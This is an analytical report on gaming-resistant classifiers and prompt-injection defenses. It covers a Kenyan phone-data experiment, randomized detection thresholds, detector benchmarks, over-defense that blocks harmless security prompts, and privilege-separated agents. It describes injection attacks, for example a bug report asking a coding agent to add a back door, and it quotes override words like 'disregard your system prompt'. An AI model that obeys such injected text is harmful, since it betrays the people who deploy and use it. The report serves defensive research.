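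People also differed in how easily they could change their behavior. Those who rated their own technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier. When differences that the survey questions did not explain are included, someone at the 90th percentile of ease found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. This spread matters more to the robust rule than the average cost does, because it makes a high feature value hard to interpret.

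Features that predicted income or intelligence equally well could differ greatly in how easily people changed them. Average battery level was one of the most predictive features and also one of the easiest to change.

The highest estimated costs are implausible as dollar amounts. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a later version of the paper, lists costs for 64 features in its appendix. Taken literally, one implies that using an Instagram app on one more day costs about $37,500. More likely, the payments produced no clear change in this feature, and the estimation method pushes the cost of such features toward infinity. The experiment is therefore good at identifying features that people readily change, but it is much weaker evidence that the others are hard to change.

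### Whether experts could have guessed the costs

Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The group included researchers, Busara staff who had not worked on the experiment, and online workers in the United States. The costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs.

The answers were only a rough guide to which features were harder to change, and they greatly understated the differences. In the answers, calls made were 1.4 times as costly to change as texts sent, but the measured ratio was about 14. Texts received were rated slightly costlier to change than calls made, when calls made were in fact about 13 times as costly. The ratings that designers assign in security work could easily contain errors this large, and none of the designers in the earlier cases could check theirs.

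Rough guesses of the costs of forging may still be useful. The 2026 appendix predicts the error of three rules for estimating income if participants knew how the rules worked. The standard rule would be off by $3.88, a robust rule with guessed costs by $3.64, and one with measured costs by $3.59. The guesses therefore gave about four-fifths of the predicted benefit of measured costs. For a rule that predicted intelligence, the guesses gave no benefit, though even measured costs gave only a tiny one.

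### The accuracy of the two rules

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to anyone whose phone use made them look like a high earner, for instance. Each participant faced either a standard rule or a robust one. Both were limited to three features so that participants could understand them.

In an ordinary regression, ten features of the phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income (an R² of 0.026) and about the same share of the variation in intelligence test results. Neither rule could therefore be much more accurate than paying everyone the same amount. Björkegren and colleagues attribute the weak predictions to a small sample of fairly similar people whom they observed for a short time.

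The weights for income show how the robust rule responded to forging costs:

| Feature | Standard rule, cents each | Robust rule, cents each |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule cut the weight on texts sent, which are very easy to change, by almost three-quarters. It cut the weight on calls, which are about 14 times as costly to change, by only 13%.

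The main comparison measures how far each payment was from what the person should have received, given their actual income or test result. The figures are root mean squared errors, which give large mistakes extra weight.

| Condition | Income, standard | Income, robust | Income and intelligence, standard | Income and intelligence, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behavior | $3.574 | $3.583 | $4.273 | $4.278 |
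| Rule in use but secret | $3.549 | $3.525 | $4.224 | $4.216 |
| Rule in use and disclosed | $3.675 | $3.484 | $4.356 | $4.189 |

The robust version was about a cent less accurate when people had no reason to change their behavior. When they knew the rule, it was more accurate by 19 cents (5%) for income and by 17 cents (4%) for income and intelligence together.

These gains are small, and each income figure for a rule in use comes from only 74 to 90 weekly observations. The results table gives no standard errors. The robust income rule was also slightly more accurate after disclosure than before, which is consistent with the theory but may be chance.

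For income, an R² of 0.026 implies that paying everyone the same amount would have given an error of about $3.62. The standard rule's error was slightly larger than that once participants knew how the rule worked, so gaming may have eliminated the little information the phone data contained. This comparison is rough because each condition involved different people.

The model's predictions provide some further support, although Björkegren and colleagues calculated them with later cost estimates than those they used to design the rules. The model predicted an error of $3.672 for the disclosed standard rule, and the actual error was $3.675. It was less accurate for the robust rule, predicting $3.585 when the error was $3.484.

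### Dropping features or retraining instead

A simpler response to gaming is to drop the features that people can change most easily. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an early version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out that this treats every feature as either impossible to forge or free to forge, when most have some cost in between. In simulations with the measured costs, dropping features made the rules harder to game but also discarded useful information, sometimes so much that accuracy fell. In extreme cases, none of the remaining features predicted well enough to use. The PDF detector with only eight features, which missed 11% of malware, had much the same problem.

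In other simulations with the measured costs, the retrained rule was nearly as accurate as the robust one after about four rounds of retraining, but then it began to get worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule eventually did worse than it had before any retraining.

### What it costs to disclose a rule

Many companies keep their scoring rules secret and revise them when they stop working. Björkegren and colleagues object that these companies learn that people are gaming the rules only by making bad decisions, which can do serious harm in lending or government. Secrecy also conflicts with laws that give people a right to an explanation, such as the European Union's data protection law, which requires organizations to provide "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

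The experiment tested the effect of disclosing the formula. Some participants learned only what the app was meant to predict. Others also saw the formula, written in words, and a calculator showing what they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts. Focus groups had trouble with decimals, so the app showed a rate of 0.3 shillings per text as 3 shillings for every 10 texts.

Across all the traits the app was meant to predict, disclosure reduced the standard rule's performance by 17% and the robust rule's by 6%. The 2020 version of the paper reported these losses as 23% and 8%, so the exact figures depend on how the researchers analyzed the data. For income and intelligence alone, the loss was about 3% for the standard rule and negligible for the robust one.

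Participants who did not know the income rule seem to have guessed badly. On average they made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although neither change was statistically significant. Those who saw the rule made about 14 more calls a week.

The experiment probably overstates how well secrecy works. Participants had only a week to respond to each secret rule, and the researchers never gave anyone a secret rule for a trait after showing them the formula for it. Only 3% of participants' phone communication was with each other, so they had little chance to exchange information. Applicants to a real lender can share what they learn and can also try repeatedly, as the man who took $30,000 apparently did on his own.

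A designer can use the model to estimate the cost of disclosing the rule before deciding whether to do so. Measuring the forging costs reveals which features the app can see, but not which ones the rule uses or how it weights them.

### What changes when the agent is an attacker

The Kenyan figures do not apply to attackers, because the participants were ordinary people who changed their phone use by hand for rewards of a few dollars. A criminal with more to gain may write a program, which makes forging easier on every account at once. Björkegren and colleagues note that the costs they measured would change if a service began to send texts automatically. A feature that volunteers did not change during a week could be trivial to forge with the right software.

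Researchers also cannot easily recruit criminals for an experiment like this one, but they may be able to use market prices instead. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2020 price list on which 1,000 Instagram likes cost $6 and 1,000 Twitter retweets cost $25, which suggests that retweets were harder to forge.

The reward also worked differently in Kenya, where each additional call earned a little more, so people changed their behavior gradually. A security classifier usually has a threshold, and an attacker gains nothing by altering an item further once it passes. An attacker who knows the threshold can make only the changes needed to pass.

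Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study this situation as a game. A defender sees a user's behavior and has to decide whether to flag the user, who is an attacker with probability p. An attacker who chooses behavior v receives

R(v) − c_d if flagged, and R(v) otherwise

where R(v) is the reward from the attack and c_d is the cost of being caught. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also pays c_fa for each false alarm.

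In most versions of this game, neither side can afford to be predictable. If the defender always uses the same threshold, the attacker stays below it. If the attacker always behaves the same way, the defender flags exactly that behavior. The solution is for the defender to choose the threshold at random, setting it on the attacker's reward and not on whichever features best separated past attacks. If the possible rewards in order are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the probability of setting the threshold at rᵢ is

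(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / c_d

for all but the ends of the range that the defender uses.

In one example, an attacker can hit a target up to 100 times, gaining 1 per hit and losing 120 if caught. The formula gives each threshold in the range a probability of 1/120. Each extra hit therefore gains the attacker 1 but raises the chance of being caught by 1/120, an expected loss of 1, so attacking more often brings no net gain.

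In this example, that range begins at 23 hits. The defender never flags 23 hits or fewer, because ordinary users access the target 20 times on average and flagging such low counts would cause too many false alarms. The defender flags 60 hits about 31% of the time and 100 hits about 64% of the time. The attacker earns 23 on average with any number of hits from 23 to 100.

The attacker's best response is to imitate ordinary users, but only those whose behavior would be most rewarding for an attack. Within the range where the defender sometimes flags and sometimes doesn't, the attacker chooses behavior v with probability

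[(1 − p) / p] × (c_fa / c_d) × P(v)

where P(v) is the share of ordinary users who behave that way. At this rate, the benefit of catching attackers exactly equals the cost of false alarms at every point in the range, so the data give the defender no reason to prefer one threshold to another. A classifier trained on such data would have nothing to learn within that range.

A defender who picks thresholds at random only has to hide the threshold chosen on each occasion. The defender's strategy guarantees a minimum result whatever the attacker does, even if the attacker knows the probability of each threshold. If the defender published a fixed threshold, attackers would know exactly how far they could go.

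The guarantee depends on assumptions about the attacker's penalties and rewards. If the penalty for being caught is small compared with the reward, the attacker attacks as hard as possible and accepts being caught. A spammer who can send tens of thousands of test messages from throwaway accounts may be close to that position. Dritsoula and colleagues also assume that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. They say this suits malicious phone apps, which can make money before a store removes them, but not spam, which earns nothing if the filter blocks it.

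### A feature the attacker does not know about

A defender can also keep an entire feature secret. Dritsoula and colleagues tested this in a small simulation of a network with one especially valuable server. The defender first looked only at how often a user accessed the server, then added the share of the user's connection attempts that failed. That share tends to be high for attackers searching a network for weaknesses.

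The defender did much better with the new feature while the attacker was unaware of it. The gain shrank when the attacker found out without the defender realizing. Once both sides had adjusted to the feature, the defender still did better than with one feature, but most of the gain was gone.

The remaining gain did not depend on secrecy. In this simulation, keeping failed connections at an ordinary level would have reduced the attacker's reward by 2.1, while being caught reduced it by only 1. The attacker therefore had no reason to forge the new feature and instead changed how often it accessed the server. The feature remained useful because it let the defender flag fewer ordinary users.

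Dritsoula and colleagues advise defenders to consider, before paying to collect a feature, how easily attackers could discover it. A feature whose value depends mostly on surprise may not be worth its cost if attackers soon learn about it. Their simulation used invented rewards and costs, so it cannot show how long a real feature would stay secret.

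## Detectors of prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model follow an outsider's instructions instead of those of the people who deployed it. It can work because the model receives its instructions and its material in the same form. If p is the developer's instruction and d is the material, such as an e-mail or a web page, the model F produces

answer = F(p + d)

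where + means that one text follows the other. Nothing forces the model to treat d only as material. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, give the example of a programming agent, a language model that can use software tools, whose job is to fix the faults in a bug report. Anyone can file a report, and if one also asks for a back door, the agent may add it.

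Many developers screen incoming text with a separate classifier, usually a small language model trained on labelled attacks and harmless prompts. It estimates the probability that a text is an attack, and the application blocks the text if that probability exceeds a threshold. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) found that a typical detector took about 15 milliseconds per text, while GPT-4o, a large language model doing the same job, took almost eight seconds. Blocked text never reaches the main model, so a false positive leaves the user without an answer.

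Attackers can write an injected instruction in any form the model will follow, whereas a malicious PDF has to contain the parts its script needs.

### Words that predict attacks but are not needed for them

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, compared several detectors, including a linear baseline that works much like the early spam filters. Its features are single words and two-word phrases, which count for more if they are frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. It converts the total score s into a probability:

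P(injection) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The words "tool" (5.9), "internal" (5.8), "disregard" (5.2), "system" (5.1) and "instructions" (4.5) had some of the largest weights. They are common in the training attacks, many of which openly tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions. A few everyday words, such as "and" and "you", had even larger weights, probably because of how people wrote the attacks.

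An attacker can write a prompt injection without words that openly override earlier instructions. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested the keyword patterns in his own detection tool on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks. The patterns caught about 92% of the attacks that openly overrode earlier instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler ones that contained no such words.

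Words that appear in prompt injections, such as "disregard" and "instructions", are also common in harmless talk about security. Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts from public datasets, and 22.7% contained such terms. The share in everyday traffic is presumably lower, because Shire and Kim had selected prompts about security, instructions and related topics.

The linear baseline gave a harmless question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky a 0.717 probability of being an attack. That corresponds to a score of about 0.93, where any score above zero means the baseline rates an attack as more likely than not. A request for help writing instructions that resist hijacking got a probability of 0.850, although the person asking was trying to prevent attacks.

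This word-level evidence covers only the linear baseline. Shire and Kim also trained two neural networks, which made similar mistakes, but they did not examine which words those networks relied on.

Keywords can be a poor test for prompt injection. One set of hand-written keyword rules caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test data, but flagged 22.9% of a larger set of harmless prompts about security.

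### A test made of harmless sentences

Flagging harmless text because it contains words common in attacks is called over-defense. Li and Liu built a test set, NotInject, to measure it:

1. Rank all words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts. For each word, subtract its rank among attacks from its rank among harmless prompts. A word in 40th place among attacks and 4,000th among harmless prompts would score 3,960.
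2. Take the highest-scoring words and remove those with no real link to attacks. A language model did the first round, and three people with security expertise did the second.
3. Have a language model write harmless sentences that contain one, two or three of the remaining words, then check them by hand.

The result was 339 sentences, 113 for each number of trigger words. Li and Liu also trained a detector to reduce over-defense, which they first called InjecGuard. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the final version as *PIGuard*, the detector's current name. The table gives results from the 2024 paper.

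| Detector | False positive rate, ordinary prompts | False positive rate, NotInject | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| PIGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard flagged almost three-quarters of ordinary harmless prompts, so its high detection rate is weak evidence that it can recognize attacks. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, hardly ever flagged the harmless sentences in NotInject, but it missed most attacks. ProtectAI's detector flagged 24% of the NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 54% of those with three.

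PIGuard had the best balance among the small detectors. But it wrongly flagged about one in seven ordinary prompts, and LakeraGuard did slightly better on both kinds of harmless text.

### Whether less trigger-word bias means better detection

To find the words that bias their detector, Li and Liu fed it every entry in its vocabulary separately. Each entry is only a word or part of a word and cannot be an attack by itself, so any entry the detector flags reveals a bias. They then had a language model write harmless texts containing one to three of the flagged entries, added these texts to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch.

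| Harmless texts added | False positive rate, NotInject | False positive rate, ordinary prompts | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 14.0% | 71.1% |

Li and Liu call the method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free", but its effect on detection depends on the number of texts used. Detection rose by 1.4 points with 1,000 texts but fell well below the starting point with 2,000. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on the same test data.

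Disguised attacks were not tested separately, so it is unclear whether removing the bias made them easier to detect. There is little reason to expect a large improvement. Harmless examples can teach a detector that "ignore" is a weak sign of an attack, but they include no attacks that avoid the word.

The size of the drop on NotInject is also an uncertain guide to real use. Li and Liu used the same prompt to generate the extra training texts and the NotInject sentences, so the two probably resemble each other in style. Results also improved somewhat on a separate set of difficult harmless prompts, where the false positive rate fell from 12.1% to 8.9%.

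### How PIDS-Bench tests detectors

Shire and Kim tested this kind of remedy on prompts from other sources. Their main dataset contains 35,000 prompts, about half of them attacks, split into 27,093 for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing. All reworded versions of a prompt stay in the same part, so a detector cannot do well merely by training on near-copies of test prompts.

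Five more test sets cover particular difficulties. The main one for over-defense has 1,472 harmless prompts about security and related topics: the 872 from public datasets and 600 deliberately difficult ones written for Shire and Kim's project. Two annotators independently checked 200 of these prompts and disagreed about only one. Another set contains 405 attacks with disguised spelling, and two contain prompts from specialist fields or in unusual formats. The last has a more even mix of attack types.

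Shire and Kim trained the first three detectors in the table on their own data and averaged the neural networks' results over five training runs. They used the other four as supplied. Because the two groups had different training data, comparisons are more reliable within each group than between them.

| Detector | F1, ordinary test | False positives, public prompts | False positives, written prompts | Disguised attacks detected | False positives, unusual formats |
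|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear baseline | 96.6% | 46.2% | 33.2% | 96.5% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 98.3% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 98.8% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa | 98.8% | 31.4% | 48.1% | 98.7% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 90.4% | 8.3% | 41.0% | 90.6% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 80.4% | 82.5% | 77.3% | 97.0% | 100% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 53.9% | 10.2% | 22.3% | 32.4% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 56.9% | 23.7% | 9.7% | 48.4% | 22.2% |

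Shire and Kim fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, to detect prompt injection. It was the most accurate detector in the ordinary test, where it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts, but it flagged almost a third of the harmless security-related prompts from public datasets. ProtectAI's detector flagged far fewer of these but missed 14% of the attacks in the ordinary test.

Over-defense varied with a prompt's phrasing as well as with particular words. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that were phrased like instructions, for example by asking the model to play a role, compared with 25% of the others. The rate also varied with the source of the prompts, even after Shire and Kim accounted for phrasing.

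Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32% of the harmless security-related prompts a probability of at least 0.9, so it made many of its mistakes with high confidence. Shire and Kim found no threshold at which any of their three detectors kept F1 at 95% or more while flagging no more than 10% of the public prompts. The lowest false positive rates at that F1 were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the linear baseline and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

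### Disguise and distribution shift

The training data contained the same kinds of altered spelling as the disguised attacks, so the high detection rates show only that detectors can learn to recognize familiar disguises. They do not show how detectors would handle new ones. Shire and Kim's simulated attackers also do not respond to the detector, so the benchmark does not measure robustness against attackers who adapt.

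Distribution shift occurs when the prompts in use differ from those in training. Shire and Kim tested its effect with 250 attacks and 250 harmless texts from each of four fields: medicine, law, finance and programming. DistilBERT detected at least 99% of attacks in the first three, but only 43.5% in programming. In law, it flagged 25% of the harmless texts on average, although this figure varied greatly between training runs. The linear baseline also flagged 25% of harmless legal texts, but still detected 92% of the attacks in programming. A single accuracy score for all four fields would hide that DistilBERT misses most attacks in programming, while the linear baseline's errors mainly block legitimate work.

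Unusual formats caused even more false alarms. Shire and Kim reformatted harmless security-related prompts as data, surrounded them with other text, or added an official-looking introduction. DeBERTa flagged 92% of the prompts with the introduction. The original prompts were already difficult, so this rate doesn't apply to reformatted text in general.

### Broader training data

Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless security-related examples to the training data and trained both neural networks again.

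| Detector | False positives, written prompts | False positives, public prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, before | 48.1% | 31.4% |
| DeBERTa, after | 0.1% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, before | 48.4% | 46.1% |
| DistilBERT, after | 1.2% | 39.0% |

The new examples resembled the project's own test prompts, and false alarms on those prompts nearly disappeared. On the public prompts, false alarms barely changed for DeBERTa and fell more for DistilBERT, though that drop could be chance. F1 stayed the same in the ordinary test but fell by one to three points on texts from specialist fields.

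These results weaken the evidence for PIGuard's remedy, since its training texts and the NotInject sentences also came from the same process. A detector can appear to have overcome its bias when it has only learned to recognize one kind of harmless text. Retraining PDF detectors on a single attack program had a similar weakness.

When Shire and Kim increased the number of examples from 100 to 419, the false positive rate on public prompts showed no clear trend, so more examples of the same kind are unlikely to help. Examples closer to what real users write might work better, but Shire and Kim did not test this. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) generated training examples to suit an application's context. Their detector missed far fewer attacks and raised far fewer false alarms on their own test sets, and they report that it also worked well on outside benchmarks.

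### Tests of position, trigger words and topic

Most of these results come from comparing collections of text that can differ in many ways at once. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate three possible causes of false alarms: the text's position in the prompt, trigger words, and unfamiliar topics.

Only the trigger-word test covers separate detectors. The other two tests cover language models trained with the StruQ and SecAlign methods to resist injected instructions.

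In the position test, the defended models received two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. The table shows how often they gave no recognizable answer to questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The original models received their questions separately.

| Model | Defense | First question unanswered | Second question unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
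| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The defended models answered most first questions but often ignored the second. For Llama 3, this may be partly intentional, because the second question was in a separate field labelled as input, and StruQ trains models to give such fields less authority than the instruction. The Mistral results are stronger evidence of position bias because both questions were in the same instruction. In another test with five questions per prompt, the original Mistral model kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate fell sharply from the second question on.

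Li and colleagues tested five detectors on the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three trigger words, then removed those words and tested the detectors again.

| Detector | False positives, ordinary prompts | With trigger words | Trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
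| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because the rest of each sentence stays the same. The trigger words account for 30 percentage points of ProtectAI's false positive rate, but only 11 of LakeraGuard's and one of Deepset's. Something else about the sentences must cause most of LakeraGuard's and Deepset's false alarms. Removing words can also garble a sentence, which might itself make it look suspicious.

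LakeraGuard's result also differs from Li and Liu's earlier one, in which it flagged about 20% of the same 113 sentences, compared with 58.5% here. The company may have changed its commercial product between the two tests, or the two teams may have used different settings.

The evidence for topic bias is weak. Li and colleagues compared average scores on three academic tests before and after defense training, but did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. Llama 3's average fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign, while Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and to 10.1% with SecAlign. Five of these six averages match the results of the position test, so the scores may have fallen because the models left second questions unanswered.

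### False positive rates that a deployment can bear

How many false alarms an application can tolerate depends on how rare attacks are. If a share π of incoming texts are attacks, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

πD / [πD + (1 − π)F]

Shire and Kim calculated the share of alarms that are real for DeBERTa at its usual threshold. The last two columns of the table, calculated by rearranging the formula, show the highest false positive rate that keeps a given share of alarms real when a detector catches 98% of attacks.

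| Attacks among incoming texts | DeBERTa's alarms that are real | Limit for half of alarms to be real | Limit for 90% to be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 89.3% | 10.9% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 43.1% | 1.0% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If one text in a thousand is an attack, a detector needs a false positive rate of about 0.1% for even half of the texts it blocks to be attacks. DeBERTa's rate on ordinary prompts was more than ten times that. Shire and Kim's 10% target applies only to their difficult harmless prompts, and they consider even 10% too high for many applications.

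Detectors for agents need especially low false positive rates because an agent may read many texts during one task. If an agent reads 50 harmless texts and the errors are independent, a rate of 1.2% gives a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. At 0.1%, the chance is about 5%.

Security-related text alone can push a detector's overall false-positive rate above the 0.1% allowed. DeBERTa flagged 31.4% of the public prompts, so it would exceed that limit if one harmless text in 300 were like them, even if it made no other mistakes. A company that sells security software would probably receive a larger share than that.

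Existing tests are often too small to measure such low false positive rates. The ordinary test in PIDS-Bench has 1,848 harmless prompts, so a rate of 0.1% would mean about two false alarms. Munirathinam cites another detector from 2026 with a rate of 0.5%, but that figure comes from only 465 test records drawn from the same kind of data as the detector's training set.

### Signals from the model's own processing

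Instead of judging a text by its words, a detector can look at how the main model processes it. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, use the model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each part of a prompt. A model has many attention heads, and each spreads a total weight of 1 over the text. For each head, BASIS calculates

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data + ε)

where S_ins is the weight on the developer's instructions, S_data is the weight on the material, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a head puts 0.3 on the instructions, 0.1 on the material and the rest on formatting marks. Its ρ is 0.75. If an injected instruction moves 0.2 from the developer's instructions to the material, ρ falls to 0.25.

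Two linear classifiers use these values from all the heads. One estimates whether the text contains an injection, and the other estimates whether the model will follow it. BASIS blocks the text only if both results are positive, because many models ignore some injections and can still do the user's task. It decides before the model starts to answer, without running a second language model.

Qin and colleagues tested BASIS on four tasks with six open models. They report that it detected injections almost perfectly and blocked far fewer texts that the model would have handled safely. They measured these unnecessary blocks separately from false alarms on clean text, so reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other.

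An attacker can reword an injection without changing its request, but the injection probably works only if it draws the model's attention. If so, attention may be harder to forge than vocabulary, though the attacker still has some influence over it because they write the text that produces it. BASIS also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that use a model through an online service usually don't have.

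### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Adaptive attackers still get past current detectors. Jacob and colleagues therefore recommend designing the application so that an injection can do little harm even if it goes undetected.

One approach builds on privilege separation, which divides the work between two agents. A privileged agent chooses actions but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined agent reads the text but cannot act. To summarize an e-mail, for instance, the quarantined agent writes the summary, and the application shows it to the user without passing it to the privileged agent.

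In its standard form, this rule excludes any task in which the privileged agent has to base its decisions on untrusted text, such as fixing a bug described in a bug report. Jacob and colleagues relax the rule by letting the quarantined agent pass on four kinds of data that cannot contain a written instruction: whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list.

They built three agents this way:

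| Agent | Untrusted text | What the privileged agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Product reviews | Median scores from 0 to 10 for support and relevance, and the number of reviews |
| Calendar | E-mails from the other person | Time slots from a fixed list |
| Bug fixing | Bug reports | The type of bug, file numbers and line numbers, and a repair plan based on these |

The shopping agent reduces each review to two whole numbers from 0 to 10, so an attacker's review can produce only 121 possible results. Taking the median across reviews limits how much one review can change the outcome. Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists, because a long enough list of numbers could encode a message.

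The tests covered 500 shopping requests, 100 simulated meetings and 180 real bug reports. No injection succeeded against the protected agents, which the paper describes as keeping "strong, non-trivial utility". Even without protection, the shopping agent fully succeeded on only 21.8% of requests, so the task itself was hard.

The protection covers injected instructions but not false information. A fake review can still earn a product a high score, and a misleading bug report can still send the agent to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from their definition of prompt injection. The method also requires the developer to know in advance what information a task needs. A bug that does not fit the fixed categories is harder to describe, and a task that requires the privileged agent to read free text still needs another defense.
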